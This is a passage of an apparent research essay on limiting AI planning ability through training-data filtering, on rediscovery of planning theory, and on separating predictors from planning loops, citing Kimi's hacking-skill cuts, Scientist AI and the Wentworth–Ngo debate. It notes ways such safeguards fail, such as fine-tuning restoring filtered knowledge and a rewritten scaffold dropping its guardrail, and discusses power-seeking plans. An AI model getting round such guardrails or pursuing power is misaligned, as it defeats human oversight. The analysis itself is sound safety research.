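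This made training 5% to 6% less efficient. Fine-tuning needed 92 million tokens of biology to restore the lost knowledge, compared with 85 million after ordinary filtering and 13 million after a leading unlearning method. The main advantage appeared in another experiment, which removed Spanish from a small bilingual model. Even with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the finished model learned at most about 2% of what that text would normally have taught it. The unlabelled text had mostly changed the part of the model already reserved for Spanish.

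### Subjects and habits

Filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly finds that filtering a whole field of science or engineering can have lasting effects, while filtering for toxic language or niche scientific topics does not. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise facts appear in a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude and can learn rudeness almost anywhere.

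In planning theory, the UCB1 formula and Pontryagin's maximum principle are precise facts that appear in a limited set of texts. Breaking a job into steps, looking ahead and changing course after a failure are habits, and examples of them appear throughout the training data. A filter could probably remove the facts, but it would leave most examples of the habits.

### The hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro

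The closest test of filtering out a practical skill comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone would be able to download and modify. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed hacking material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding, as Baptista reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

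*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The previous model, K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks. The released K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The extra training therefore added 48 percentage points with the cuts and 57 without them, so the cuts prevented only a sixth of the gain.

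Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, and that it learned the skill from broad coding data. Models seem even more likely to learn planning without deliberate training, because practising any long task also means practising planning.

However, the experiment filtered only the data used in the later part of the model's training. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is K3 with much more training on top, so it presumably retained whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Filtering from the beginning might have achieved more.

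### Planning theory under other names

A filter for planning theory would also have to recognise the theory in subjects that use different words for it.

| Where it appears | Name | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | Least action | The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, apart from a sign |
| Applied mathematics | Riccati equations | The value function for linear systems with quadratic costs |
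| Computer science | Shortest paths | The Bellman equation without chance |
| Economics | Backward induction | Solving the last decision first |
| Ecology | Optimal foraging | When to give up on a declining option |
| Genetics | Sequence alignment | Dynamic programming on strings of letters |
| Chess commentary | Variations | Tree search against an opponent |
| Project management | Critical path | Working back from a deadline |

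If one road from a town runs 30 kilometres to a village 50 kilometres from the coast, and the only other road runs 20 kilometres to a village 70 kilometres from the coast, then the town is 80 kilometres from the coast, because 30 + 50 is less than 20 + 70. This calculation uses the Bellman equation with distances in place of rewards, and every route planner uses something like it. The equation P² − P − 1 = 0, which gave the best rule for keeping the cart on its mark, is a simple Riccati equation.

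In ecology, Eric Charnov proved in 1976 that an animal feeding in patches should leave a patch when its rate of finding food there falls to the average rate for the whole habitat, including travel time between patches. The same rule applies to a prospector or a research group deciding when to abandon a project.

A blocklist would work poorly for this theory. O'Brien's team kept a term on their blocklist only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their sample of biology papers were in the targeted papers. "Markov decision process" would pass a similar test, but "state", "action", "value" and "policy" would not, because physicists, lawyers and insurers use them too. A blocklist could also miss a chess commentary that explains a ten-move plan without any technical term from planning theory.

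A classifier that understands context would do better, but Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds text about a subject, which is not always the text that improves a capability. They give the example of GPT-2, which picked up some French from stray phrases in English web pages. They suggest that developers could instead measure how much each piece of text contributes to a capability and remove the most influential pieces. For planning, those might well be computer code, games and worked problems more than textbooks on control.

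Knowledge localisation may not solve the problem either. Spanish is easy to tell from English, so the model stored what it learned from unlabelled Spanish text in the part of the network reserved for Spanish. But a derivation of Hamilton's equations belongs to both mechanics and control. If the model stored it in the part reserved for control theory, deleting that part would damage its knowledge of physics, and if it stored the derivation elsewhere, some of the control theory would remain.

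### What a filter would remove by mistake

A filter's recall is the share of targeted documents that it catches, and its precision is the share of the documents it catches that are targets. A blocklist from O'Brien's team, used without the team's biology classifier, had 98% recall but only 44% precision, which led to the loss of more than 8% of the training data. Shilov and colleagues cite these figures but attribute them to the classifier.

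The strict filter removed 8.4% of the documents used in the main phase of training. At the 44% precision measured in a test, 3.7% of all documents would have been real targets and 4.7% would have been removed by mistake. This split is only illustrative, because 36% of the test documents were targets, a far higher share than on the web. When O'Brien's team added the classifier and had it reject only documents that scored above 0.5 out of 1, the filter removed 0.94% of documents. If that is close to the true share of targets, the strict filter's blocklist removed about 7.5% of all documents by mistake.

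A larger share of the documents a filter removes are mistakes when its targets are rare. Suppose a filter catches 98% of its targets and wrongly rejects 1% of everything else. If 4% of documents are targets, about 80% of the documents it removes are targets. If the targets are textbooks and papers on planning theory, and these make up 0.1% of documents, the filter removes about ten harmless documents for every target.

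The losses fall mostly on texts that resemble the target, so losing 1% of the web, or even 8%, matters more than a random loss of the same size, which would matter little. Rathi and Radford's filter for medicine slightly weakened the model in biology but not in other subjects. The texts closest to planning theory cover control engineering, analytical mechanics, experimental design and the alignment of genetic sequences, which an AI for science and engineering would need.

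### Theorems, plans or records of action

How much ability a model loses also depends on what developers want the filter to remove. The narrowest filter would remove only textbooks, papers and lectures on dynamic programming, optimal control and reinforcement learning, which are the easiest material to find. Without them, a model would know less about methods that are hard to invent, such as the change of variable that lets a rocket compute its landing path fast enough to follow it. It would also be worse at designing aircraft controls and fusion experiments. It could probably still plan a journey or a week of laboratory work about as well, since people write about such plans without using the theory.

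A much broader filter would remove all planning content, including any text where someone works out what to do to reach a goal. A filter that could find it all would probably weaken a model's planning the most. But much of science is written this way. Chemists plan a synthesis backwards from the molecule they want to ingredients they can buy, mathematicians reduce a theorem to a series of lemmas, and programmers explain how they tracked down a fault. A model trained without such texts might know many results but be unable to produce new ones. Rathi and Radford tried filters that removed up to half of all tokens, and the more aggressive ones made the models worse at everything.

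Developers could instead leave out transcripts in which a person or program takes an action, sees the result and chooses the next action, along with the reinforcement learning tasks that generate new transcripts. Developers produce many of these transcripts on purpose, so they could omit those without a classifier. The model would still learn physics, chemistry and even control theory, but would get much less practice at carrying out long tasks.

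Doing this for one subject at a time has limits. Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro by reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains, and practice at coding evidently carried over to hacking. To weaken planning in general, a developer would have to give up most training of this kind. The resulting AI could still analyse data and answer questions, but it would be less useful for writing large programs or running a laboratory. No experiment has compared the three targets, but for limiting what an AI can do, records of action look like a better target than theorems.

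### When partial removal is enough

The best argument for filtering is that it doesn't have to be complete. Yudkowsky made the same point about epistemic exclusion, and Moonshot aimed only to keep its downloadable model from pushing AI's hacking abilities past their existing limits.

A modest loss of skill can also have a large effect on a long task. Moonshot's cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. If a plan needed ten steps in a row, each as hard as one of those hacking tasks, the chance of completing it would fall from 37% to 12%. This assumes that one failure ruins the plan. The chance would fall much less for an agent that notices a failed step and tries another way.

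Imperfect classifiers can still be useful for filtering training data, at least when developers can do without some of the good data. Rathi and Radford found that a filter set to remove almost all the unwanted text can work even if it also removes much of the useful text by mistake, provided the model is large enough. A larger model can learn more from the useful text that remains.

Filtering also works better alongside other safeguards. Rathi and Radford argue that an advanced model without knowledge of a dangerous subject would have to reason about it at length, which would give monitoring programs more to detect. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could supply the missing knowledge only to trusted users. Developers could then include chapters on control theory in the prompt for an aircraft designer, while other users would get the filtered model without them. Shilov's method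 would allow something similar from a single training run, since developers could keep one copy of the model with the reserved part intact.

These arrangements depend on the developer controlling what text reaches the model after training, which is harder for planning theory than for weapons biology. O'Brien's team expect good fine-tuning data to be a serious obstacle for anyone trying to restore dangerous biology, because the papers and test questions the team used cost more than $200,000 to produce. Planning theory is in textbooks that anyone can download for free. A description of value iteration fits on one page, so an agent with web access could find it with a single search.

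## Working the theory out again without being taught it

An AI with no web access, trained on text that never mentioned value iteration, might still work the method out. A story from the Second World War shows what that would involve. In early 1943 Garret Schuyler, a US Navy captain, complained to the statistician Allen Wallis that the rules for testing ammunition could require thousands of rounds when a seasoned officer could tell after a few hundred that the rest were unnecessary. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman, a colleague in his research group at Columbia University, realised that a good rule for stopping early would be valuable. They couldn't find one, so they took the problem to the mathematician Abraham Wald, who solved it within days.

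The officer already had the skill, Wallis and Friedman saw that a theory would be useful, and Wald supplied the theorem. An AI deprived of planning theory might recover the skill, the insight that a theory would be useful, or the theorem without recovering the other two.

### Discoveries made more than once

Wald's test updates the odds between two hypotheses after each result and stops when the odds favor either one strongly enough. Suppose the factory owner makes test parts on a machine that doesn't wear any further during testing. A spoiled part is four times as likely from a Worn machine as from a Good one, and a sound part is two-thirds as likely. If the owner starts at even odds and stops at 19 to 1 in favor of either hypothesis, the test is wrong about 5% of the time, whether the machine is Worn or Good. By Wald's approximation, it takes about 9 parts on average if the machine is Worn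 and 12 if it is Good. A test that uses a fixed number of parts needs about 20 to be equally reliable.

Alan Turing's codebreakers at Bletchley Park were already using the same calculation against the German navy's Enigma cipher. Instead of multiplying odds, they added logarithms, measured in a unit called the ban. One ban is a factor of ten in the odds. George Barnard developed similar methods for industrial inspection at Britain's Ministry of Supply. Secrecy kept Turing's version out of the open literature for decades.

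Other parts of the theory have similar histories.

| Idea | Usual credit | Others who reached it, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential testing | Wald, 1943 | Turing's group, about 1941; Barnard, during the war |
| Dynamic programming | Bellman, early 1950s | Pierre Massé, 1946; Isaacs, 1951 |
| Maximum principle | Pontryagin's group, 1956 | Constantin Carathéodory, 1935; Magnus Hestenes, 1950 |
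| Kalman filter | Rudolf Kalman, 1960 | Thorvald Thiele, 1880; Peter Swerling, 1959; Ruslan Stratonovich, about 1960 |

These discoveries were not all independent or equally complete. Bellman, Isaacs and Hestenes did their work for RAND, and Isaacs recalled presenting his version of the principle of optimality in seminars there slightly before Bellman's appeared. Hestenes had most of the maximum principle but not its full treatment of limits on the control. Stratonovich solved a more general filtering problem than Kalman did. Massé is a clearer example of independent discovery, since he was a French engineer working out how much water a hydroelectric reservoir should release now and how much it should keep.

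Several of these people saw little importance in what they had found. Isaacs came to regard his principle as a truism and mentioned it only by name in his 1965 book, a decision he later regretted. Hestenes wrote up his result as a RAND report and meant to publish it properly, but took about 15 years to do so. The short step from the Hamilton-Jacobi equation to the control version had been possible since the 1830s, but more than a century passed before anyone made much use of it, partly because there were no electronic computers to solve the resulting equations.

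Judging by its history, the theory seems easier to derive than to recognise as important. But the people who derived it were exceptional mathematicians who knew probability and the calculus of variations. The record also leaves out everyone who faced the same problems and made no progress.

### Language models that stop in 1913 or 1930

A vintage language model, trained only on text from before some date, comes closer to an experiment. A cutoff at the end of 1930 removes the work of Wald, Bellman and Pontryagin and every later textbook, but keeps the work of Hamilton and Jacobi.

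In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model of this kind with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English. They tested whether it could learn to program in Python, although its training text predates digital computers. Each prompt included a few example programs, and the model had 100 tries at each problem. It solved only problems that needed a single line or a small change to an example. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Vintage models improved slowly with size.

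Some later knowledge got through the filter. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name the US president in 1936 and some of his laws. The larger model could give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks typically come from misdated documents and from modern introductions to old books.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care over leaks. They trained TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. When they taught it to follow instructions, they limited its answers to words from the historical source text and a short list of function words. To check the cutoff, they measured the probability the model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events, and it was lower for later events.

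That check is weaker than it looks. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, found a similar rise in surprise among models of older text whose training data continued past that date. One of them had trained on a collection that included the history used as the test. Developers who filtered out planning theory would have the same trouble confirming that it was gone.

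The most direct attempt at rediscovery is Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained only on text from before 1900. According to 张, Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and hoped it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. It once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it mostly failed and produced plausible phrases in the style of its sources.

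These failures show little about what a strong model would do with a gap in its knowledge, because the models were weak. On easy school science questions with about four choices each, Luo and colleagues report scores of 43% for TypewriterLM, 56% for talkie and 77% for a modern model with only 4 billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, talkie's training took about 2 × 10²² operations, roughly a fifteenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Scanned old text is also poor training data. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts.

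Vintage models are especially weak at writing out an answer, which any derivation requires. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that vintage models led on questions about the period when the test measured the probability they gave each answer, but could not compete with commercial models when they had to write the answer themselves. Levine's team planned a GPT-3-level model for the summer of 2026 and estimated that enough old text exists for one like the original ChatGPT. Even that model would be far behind current systems.

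### Removing a result and asking for it again

*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes a test that could be run on a modern model. The experimenter picks a theorem or algorithm and lists everything that leads to it, including lemmas, paraphrases and indirect chains of reasoning (the "forget-closure"). The experimenter then makes the model unlearn the whole list, checks for remaining traces, and asks it to derive the result from permitted axioms and tools. They check the answer with a proof checker or hidden test cases. Yang reports no experiment.

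For the Bellman equation, the forget-closure overlaps with mechanics, as a filter's targets do. If the closure includes the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, the model might fail to rederive the Bellman equation only because unlearning damaged its knowledge of physics. If the closure leaves that equation out, the model needs only a few lines to derive the answer. Even if the model succeeds, it might be recalling a result that unlearning had only hidden. Filtering the theory out before training would avoid that second problem, but it would require training a new model.

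The test also asks for the result, so the model learns that there is something to find. Schuyler's complaint did the same for Wald.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, studied how models make correct guesses about things they have never seen. Their theory depends on the monofact rate, the share of training statements that appear exactly once. A high monofact rate suggests that many true statements are missing from the data, just as a butterfly collector who keeps catching species only once can infer that many others remain uncaught. A model whose probabilities match those of its data will then spread some probability over unseen statements. The true ones are discoveries and the false ones are errors. If the monofact rate is 20% and half of the plausible new statements are true, discoveries can make up at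 most about 10% of the model's output, with at least as many errors.

Uzunoglu's team tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects. Raising the monofact rate consistently produced more discoveries. Varied facts from another science could also help, but only if the training included data from the field in question. This is mildly encouraging for anyone designing a filter, since the filter removes that data. But a new material is partly a guess that only an experiment can confirm, whereas the Bellman equation follows from its assumptions, so a model that can reason from them doesn't need to guess it.

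### Seventeen million lines and a table of forty numbers

Frontier models can reason much further than that. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. The hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms that it is correct, after checks with several independent programs.

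*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites reporting that Alpöge guided Claude for months and that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so the claimed proof was not a rediscovery from a restricted library. OpenAI's October release of mathematical results is a better comparison for a short derivation, because most of those results came from a single prompt.

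The Bellman equation takes far less to work out. Suppose someone asks a model that has never read about dynamic programming to write a program that finds the best 20-period plan for the factory machine. The obvious program tries each action and, for every state that might follow, calls itself with one fewer period left. Starting from Good, this takes about 433 million calls. Nearly all of them repeat earlier work, since there are only 40 combinations of the two states and the twenty possible numbers of periods left. If the program stores each answer the first time, it computes at most 40 numbers, and the table of those numbers is Bellman's value function.

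Programmers call this trick memoization and use it for many tasks unrelated to planning. A model that can write good code would probably use it as soon as a program ran too slowly, without treating it as a theory.

Some of the theory is much harder to work out. Allied analysts failed to solve the bandit problem during the Second World War, and Gittins's index solution came three decades later. Specialists also took years to find the regret bounds for exploration and the change of variable that lets rockets compute their landing paths. A model that can help settle the Riemann hypothesis could probably derive many of these results if someone stated the problem, but no one has tested this on a frontier model without the relevant literature.

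Stating the problem may be harder than solving it. In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that a language model could plausibly prove theorems from Einstein's assumptions but could not have come up with the assumptions themselves. Einstein had very little data to generalise from, and premises cannot be deduced, so Zahavy thinks finding them takes a further ability, inventing explanatory hypotheses. AI's mathematical results in 2026 only partly answer this argument, because people had posed the most famous questions long before. In May an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. According to 张, the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance that included small new abstractions of the AI's own but still combined ideas from the existing literature.

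This limit gives less protection for planning theory than it would for general relativity. An engineer who asks for the cheapest way to run a reactor over the next week has already specified a goal, a series of decisions and a deadline. To start rediscovering the theory, the model only has to detect that its first program is slow, without first working out that such problems deserve a theory.

### Planning learned by practice

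Like Schuyler's seasoned officer, birds have no theory to follow. In 1978 John Krebs, Alejandro Kacelnik and Peter Taylor gave great tits a two-armed bandit problem, a choice between two perches that delivered food at different rates. The birds tried both, then settled on the better one after about as many trials as they would have under the optimal policy.

Neural networks can acquire the same skill through meta-reinforcement learning, in which a network practises on many related tasks until it can learn a new one quickly. In 2016, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind introduced one version, and Yan Duan and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI introduced another. A network with a memory plays thousands of short bandit games, each with new payout rates, and receives its last action and reward as inputs. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts its connections across the games. The experimenters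 then freeze the connections, but in a new game the network still explores and then settles on a good arm, using only its memory. In both studies, the trained networks performed about as well as standard methods such as UCB and Thompson sampling on many of the bandit problems.

One of Wang's experiments required giving up immediate reward for information. Among ten ordinary arms, one gave a reward of 5 and the others gave 1. An eleventh arm never gave more than 1, but its reward identified the good arm, so 0.3 meant arm three. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then pulled the right one. UCB1 treats the arms as unrelated and would have to try them all. The network learned to do this without reading any text about information gain or anything else.

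Planning several moves ahead can also develop this way. In the puzzle game *Sokoban*, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a cramped warehouse and can't pull them back, so one careless push may make a level impossible. Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on it in 2019 without giving it a search procedure or a model of the game. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues looked inside a network of the same design in three steps:

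1. They trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to read the network's internal activity for each square of the board. The probes could predict from which direction the player would next step onto the square and in which direction a box would next leave it.
2. They followed these predictions over time. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network replaced routes that turned out not to work. Extra computation before the first move made the plans more accurate.
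3. They altered the internal activity to represent a different route, and the network usually took that route.

The third step is the most important, because a probe alone might pick up information that the network never uses. Bush and colleagues found evidence that this network forms plans and acts on them. Richens and colleagues' theorem could not show this, because it proves only that a policy contains the information in a world model.

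Machines have also found learning rules that people hadn't designed. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2025 that they had let a population of agents play 57 Atari games while a second network, trained to raise the agents' scores, determined how they learned from experience. The resulting rule outperformed every existing one on the Atari benchmark, including MuZero's, and also did well on games that weren't used to discover it. The agents made some predictions that the designers had given no set meaning. Some of these rose shortly before large rewards, and the rule used later predictions to correct earlier ones, much as methods based on the Bellman equation do.

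But the developers had built parts of the theory into the training programs in these experiments. Oh's team supplied an ordinary value estimate alongside the unlabelled predictions. The methods that trained the bandit and *Sokoban* networks also used value estimates, discounting and other standard parts of reinforcement learning. The networks learned skills from this training without being given any statement of the theory.

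A skill acquired this way can be much narrower than a theorem. The *Sokoban* network can't schedule repairs, and a network trained on short bandit games may do badly in long ones. Mullainathan's group found a similar gap in physics. 张 reports that the group trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned from them, but it arrived at a different wrong law of gravity for each system.

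Broader practice, like the reinforcement learning that Kimi K3.1 Pro received, should produce broader skill. Removing Bellman's papers from the text a model is trained on would not change that practice.

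## Knowing how to plan and running a planning loop

A planning loop is a running process that observes, plans, acts and replans towards a goal. A textbook on dynamic programming only explains how to do this, and a model that has learned to plan, whether from textbooks or from practice, does nothing until someone runs it. If the danger comes from the loop, developers could leave planning theory in the training data and instead restrict how people run the model.

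### Eight lines of code

A planning loop for the factory machine needs six things that a textbook lacks: a goal that stays the same from one decision to the next, current readings, a search over possible actions, a connection to the controls, a memory of what has happened, and repetition. A language model can do the searching. A scaffold, the ordinary program code around a model that calls it repeatedly and connects it to tools, can do the rest, and it can be very short:

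```
goal = "Earn as much as possible from the machine"
history = []
while not stopped():
    reading = observe()
    reply = model(goal, history, reading)
    action = extract_action(reply)
    result = carry_out(action)
    history.append((reading, action, result))
```

None of the eight lines contains any planning theory, and only the goal refers to the machine, though the functions that read the sensors and work the controls need some code of their own. Without the "while" line, the program would make one decision and stop, and without "carry_out" it would only recommend actions.

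Most research scaffolds do more than this, though the part that acts can still be small. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. The agent acts through a single line of code, which sends up to 100 moves and compares the results with the agent's predictions.

A bare loop often works badly, even with a strong model. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a scaffold for the same games that works as follows:

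1. The model writes a program that predicts the effect of each action.
2. The scaffold replays every past move through this program and reports the wrong predictions, which the model uses to correct it.
3. The scaffold searches the program for moves that reach a target the model has chosen, without touching the real game.
4. The scaffold makes these moves one at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction.

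The benchmark's score reflects how many levels a player completes and how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 1.2% and 20.2% in the basic scaffold, which offers no extra tools, 45% to 62% with ordinary coding tools, and 86% to 99% with Schema.

Schema's advantage came partly from planning. On the ten hardest games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% with the full scaffold and 59.2% without the search tools. An accurate world model was not enough for efficient play. In one level, the agent's program had correctly predicted all 252 earlier moves, but the agent needed 233 actions without the search tools and 65 with the full scaffold.

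The search tools are standard textbook methods, such as breadth-first search. Developers who removed planning theory from a model's training data would therefore gain little if the scaffold supplied those methods anyway. A model that reasons better also needs less help from the scaffold. On DiG-bench, another set of games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort won 11 of 21 games in a basic scaffold and 19 with Schema. At maximum effort, it won 19 in the basic scaffold and 21 with Schema.

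### Stating the rule and following it

A model can also know a method but fail to follow it within a single reply. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2, a Google language model with 27 billion parameters, a bandit problem whose arms were coloured buttons. They told the model to write out the upper-confidence-bound rule, calculate each button's score and then act on the result.

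The model's calculations picked out the right button 87% of the time. When they were correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose greedily, pressing the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%). The greedy choice differs from the right one only when the right button is still untried, so the model was mostly failing to explore. In a related test with ten buttons and 50 presses, it tried only 6.5 buttons on average.

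Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters on the rewards from such problems. Regret fell for both, and the share of buttons the smaller model tried rose by 12 percentage points. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons during training raised that share from about 50% to 70%. These results show that practice improves exploration. But both models were smaller than the one that got 87% of its calculations right, so the results don't measure how much training would narrow that model's gap.

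A simpler remedy was for the program to make the 27-billion-parameter model try every button once at the start. The model then performed nearly as well as the upper-confidence-bound algorithm, which is the theory's own rule. It could use the information from those first tries but did not gather it without being made to.

### From stacking blocks to long plans

Gemma 2 was released in 2024, and language models have improved at planning very quickly since then. The standard early test was Blocksworld, in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. *PlanBench* (2022) introduced a set of such tests and described the early models as "pretty ineffective" at reasoning about actions. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GPT-4 solved about 34% of the Blocksworld problems.

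By September 2024, the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the planning problems in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). No such model reached 5% on the same problems with the names disguised, which suggested that the models relied on familiar words. OpenAI's o1-preview, trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only 23.6% of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. When the goal was impossible, it still produced a full plan 54% of the time.

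In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new, much harder tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and checked every plan with a program. They also replaced all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches for plans by fixed rules.

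| Solver | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

The classical planners needed only one processor core and often finished in seconds, while the language models needed far more computing power. Classical planners are also still clearly better at finding the shortest plan, rather than just any working plan. Some models still struggled with long tasks in 2026. *SokoBench* (2026) concluded from earlier tests that planning gets worse as problems get longer, and *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, scored 87% on tasks it labels "1-step" and 64% on "3-step" tasks.

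The models in the table had no tools and did not run in a planning loop. Each wrote a whole plan in one reply, and some of the valid plans had hundreds of steps. A system can therefore search for a plan without carrying it out, and AI safety researchers disagree about whether that makes it safe.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for separating knowledge from action. The core of its design, Scientist AI, is a Predictor that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Before training, developers rewrite most sources as records of who claimed what, so a threat in a novel becomes a fact about the novel, which the Predictor has to explain rather than imitate.

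Training fits the Predictor to a fixed set of data and never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. The Predictor can still forecast what an agent would do or what an action would cause. If the system needs to act, a scaffold written in ordinary code acts by explicit rules that people can audit. The scaffold includes a guardrail, which uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. An increase of 2.3 multiplies the odds by about ten. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer.

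The safety argument depends on four main assumptions:

- Among possible Predictors with about the same training error, only a tiny share are dangerous.
- Training doesn't greatly increase that share.
- Neither the training process nor any choice between versions of the Predictor uses the consequences of its answers, and the scaffold makes its own choices only by audited rules.
- Nobody has designed the data or the starting assumptions to steer the Predictor towards harmful answers.

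By the main theorem, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of error, multiplied by the most that training can increase that share. For example, if the share is at most one in a billion and training raises it at most a thousandfold, the chance is at most one in a million. In practice, nobody can calculate either number directly.

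Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This caveat matters because the errors of a Predictor that had somehow acquired an aim would be far from independent.

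Their Appendix C.1 addresses the objection that a useful AI has to run experiments, search databases and execute code, often in something like a planning loop. They reply that the scaffold or people can do these things. A tool call is allowed only if it makes the answer to the current question more accurate, and the Predictor may receive its result only as information to take into account. For any learned component that chooses tool calls, success should mean better prediction, not some effect on the world. The argument would not cover training the Predictor itself on feedback from its own actions.

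Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees "do not preclude" using the Predictor inside an agent, and they leave misuse and the safety of such agents for other work. It would be easy to build a scaffold that queries the Predictor for the probability that each available action would achieve a goal, carries out the action with the highest probability, and repeats. The guardrail is also part of the scaffold, so anyone who could rewrite the scaffold could leave out the guardrail.

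Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* proposes limiting the tasks instead. It describes advanced AI as a collection of services that each do a defined job with limited time and resources, deliver the result and stop. A service that designs a circuit, for example, needs no goal beyond finishing the design. People could combine many such services to do very ambitious work, with only the people holding long-term goals.

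### Searching without acting

A model without a planning loop may still optimise when asked for the best action. Hubinger raises this problem for microscope AI, a proposal to train a predictive model and have people study its internals to find out what it has learned. He thinks it quite likely that any world model able to answer "what is the best action for agent A to take in state x?" must implicitly run some optimisation algorithm. If so, developers would have to block such questions, have the model estimate the answers without optimising, or find another way to make the questions safe.

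A model could handle one factory machine with a stored list of two answers. For fifty machines that share a repair crew, the list would be far too long to store, so a model that answers well has to compute its answers. Corrêa's team also made recall less likely by generating new tasks, whose answers a model was less likely to have seen.

But working out the best action is different from trying to get someone to take it. A route planner optimises when it searches for the best route, but it doesn't change its directions to make the driver more likely to follow them. Hubinger's argument gives reason to doubt that a good world model can be free of optimisation, but it doesn't show that the model would choose its answers for their effects. The training in Scientist AI is meant to prevent the model from choosing answers that way.

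John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, argues that a plan can be dangerous whatever produced it. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* presents his argument as a paraphrased conversation. If every possible plan for curing cancer were ranked by how likely it is to work, most of the plans near the top would pursue convergent instrumental goals such as resources and power. Most ways of acquiring resources and power are bad for people, because a plan has to meet many conditions to respect what people value. If 30 independent conditions each ruled out half the plans, only about one in a billion would meet them all.

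Nothing on this list has a goal or takes an action. Even an honest system that only prints plans would have to find one of the rare harmless ones. People could inspect its output, but they might not recognise a harmful plan, and they might have to read a great many before reaching a good one. Yudkowsky took a similar position in a written debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in 2021. He argued that the danger comes from finding actions that lead to a hard-to-reach outcome, regardless of which system finds them or who carries them out.

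Ngo replied to Wentworth's version of the argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same form but clearly fails for chess, where programs search with superhuman skill and harm nobody. Its defenders therefore have to explain why curing cancer is more like taking over the galaxy than like playing chess. Ngo added that people are badly suited to many kinds of abstract thinking, so a system with much less drive to act in the world than people have might still surpass them at science.

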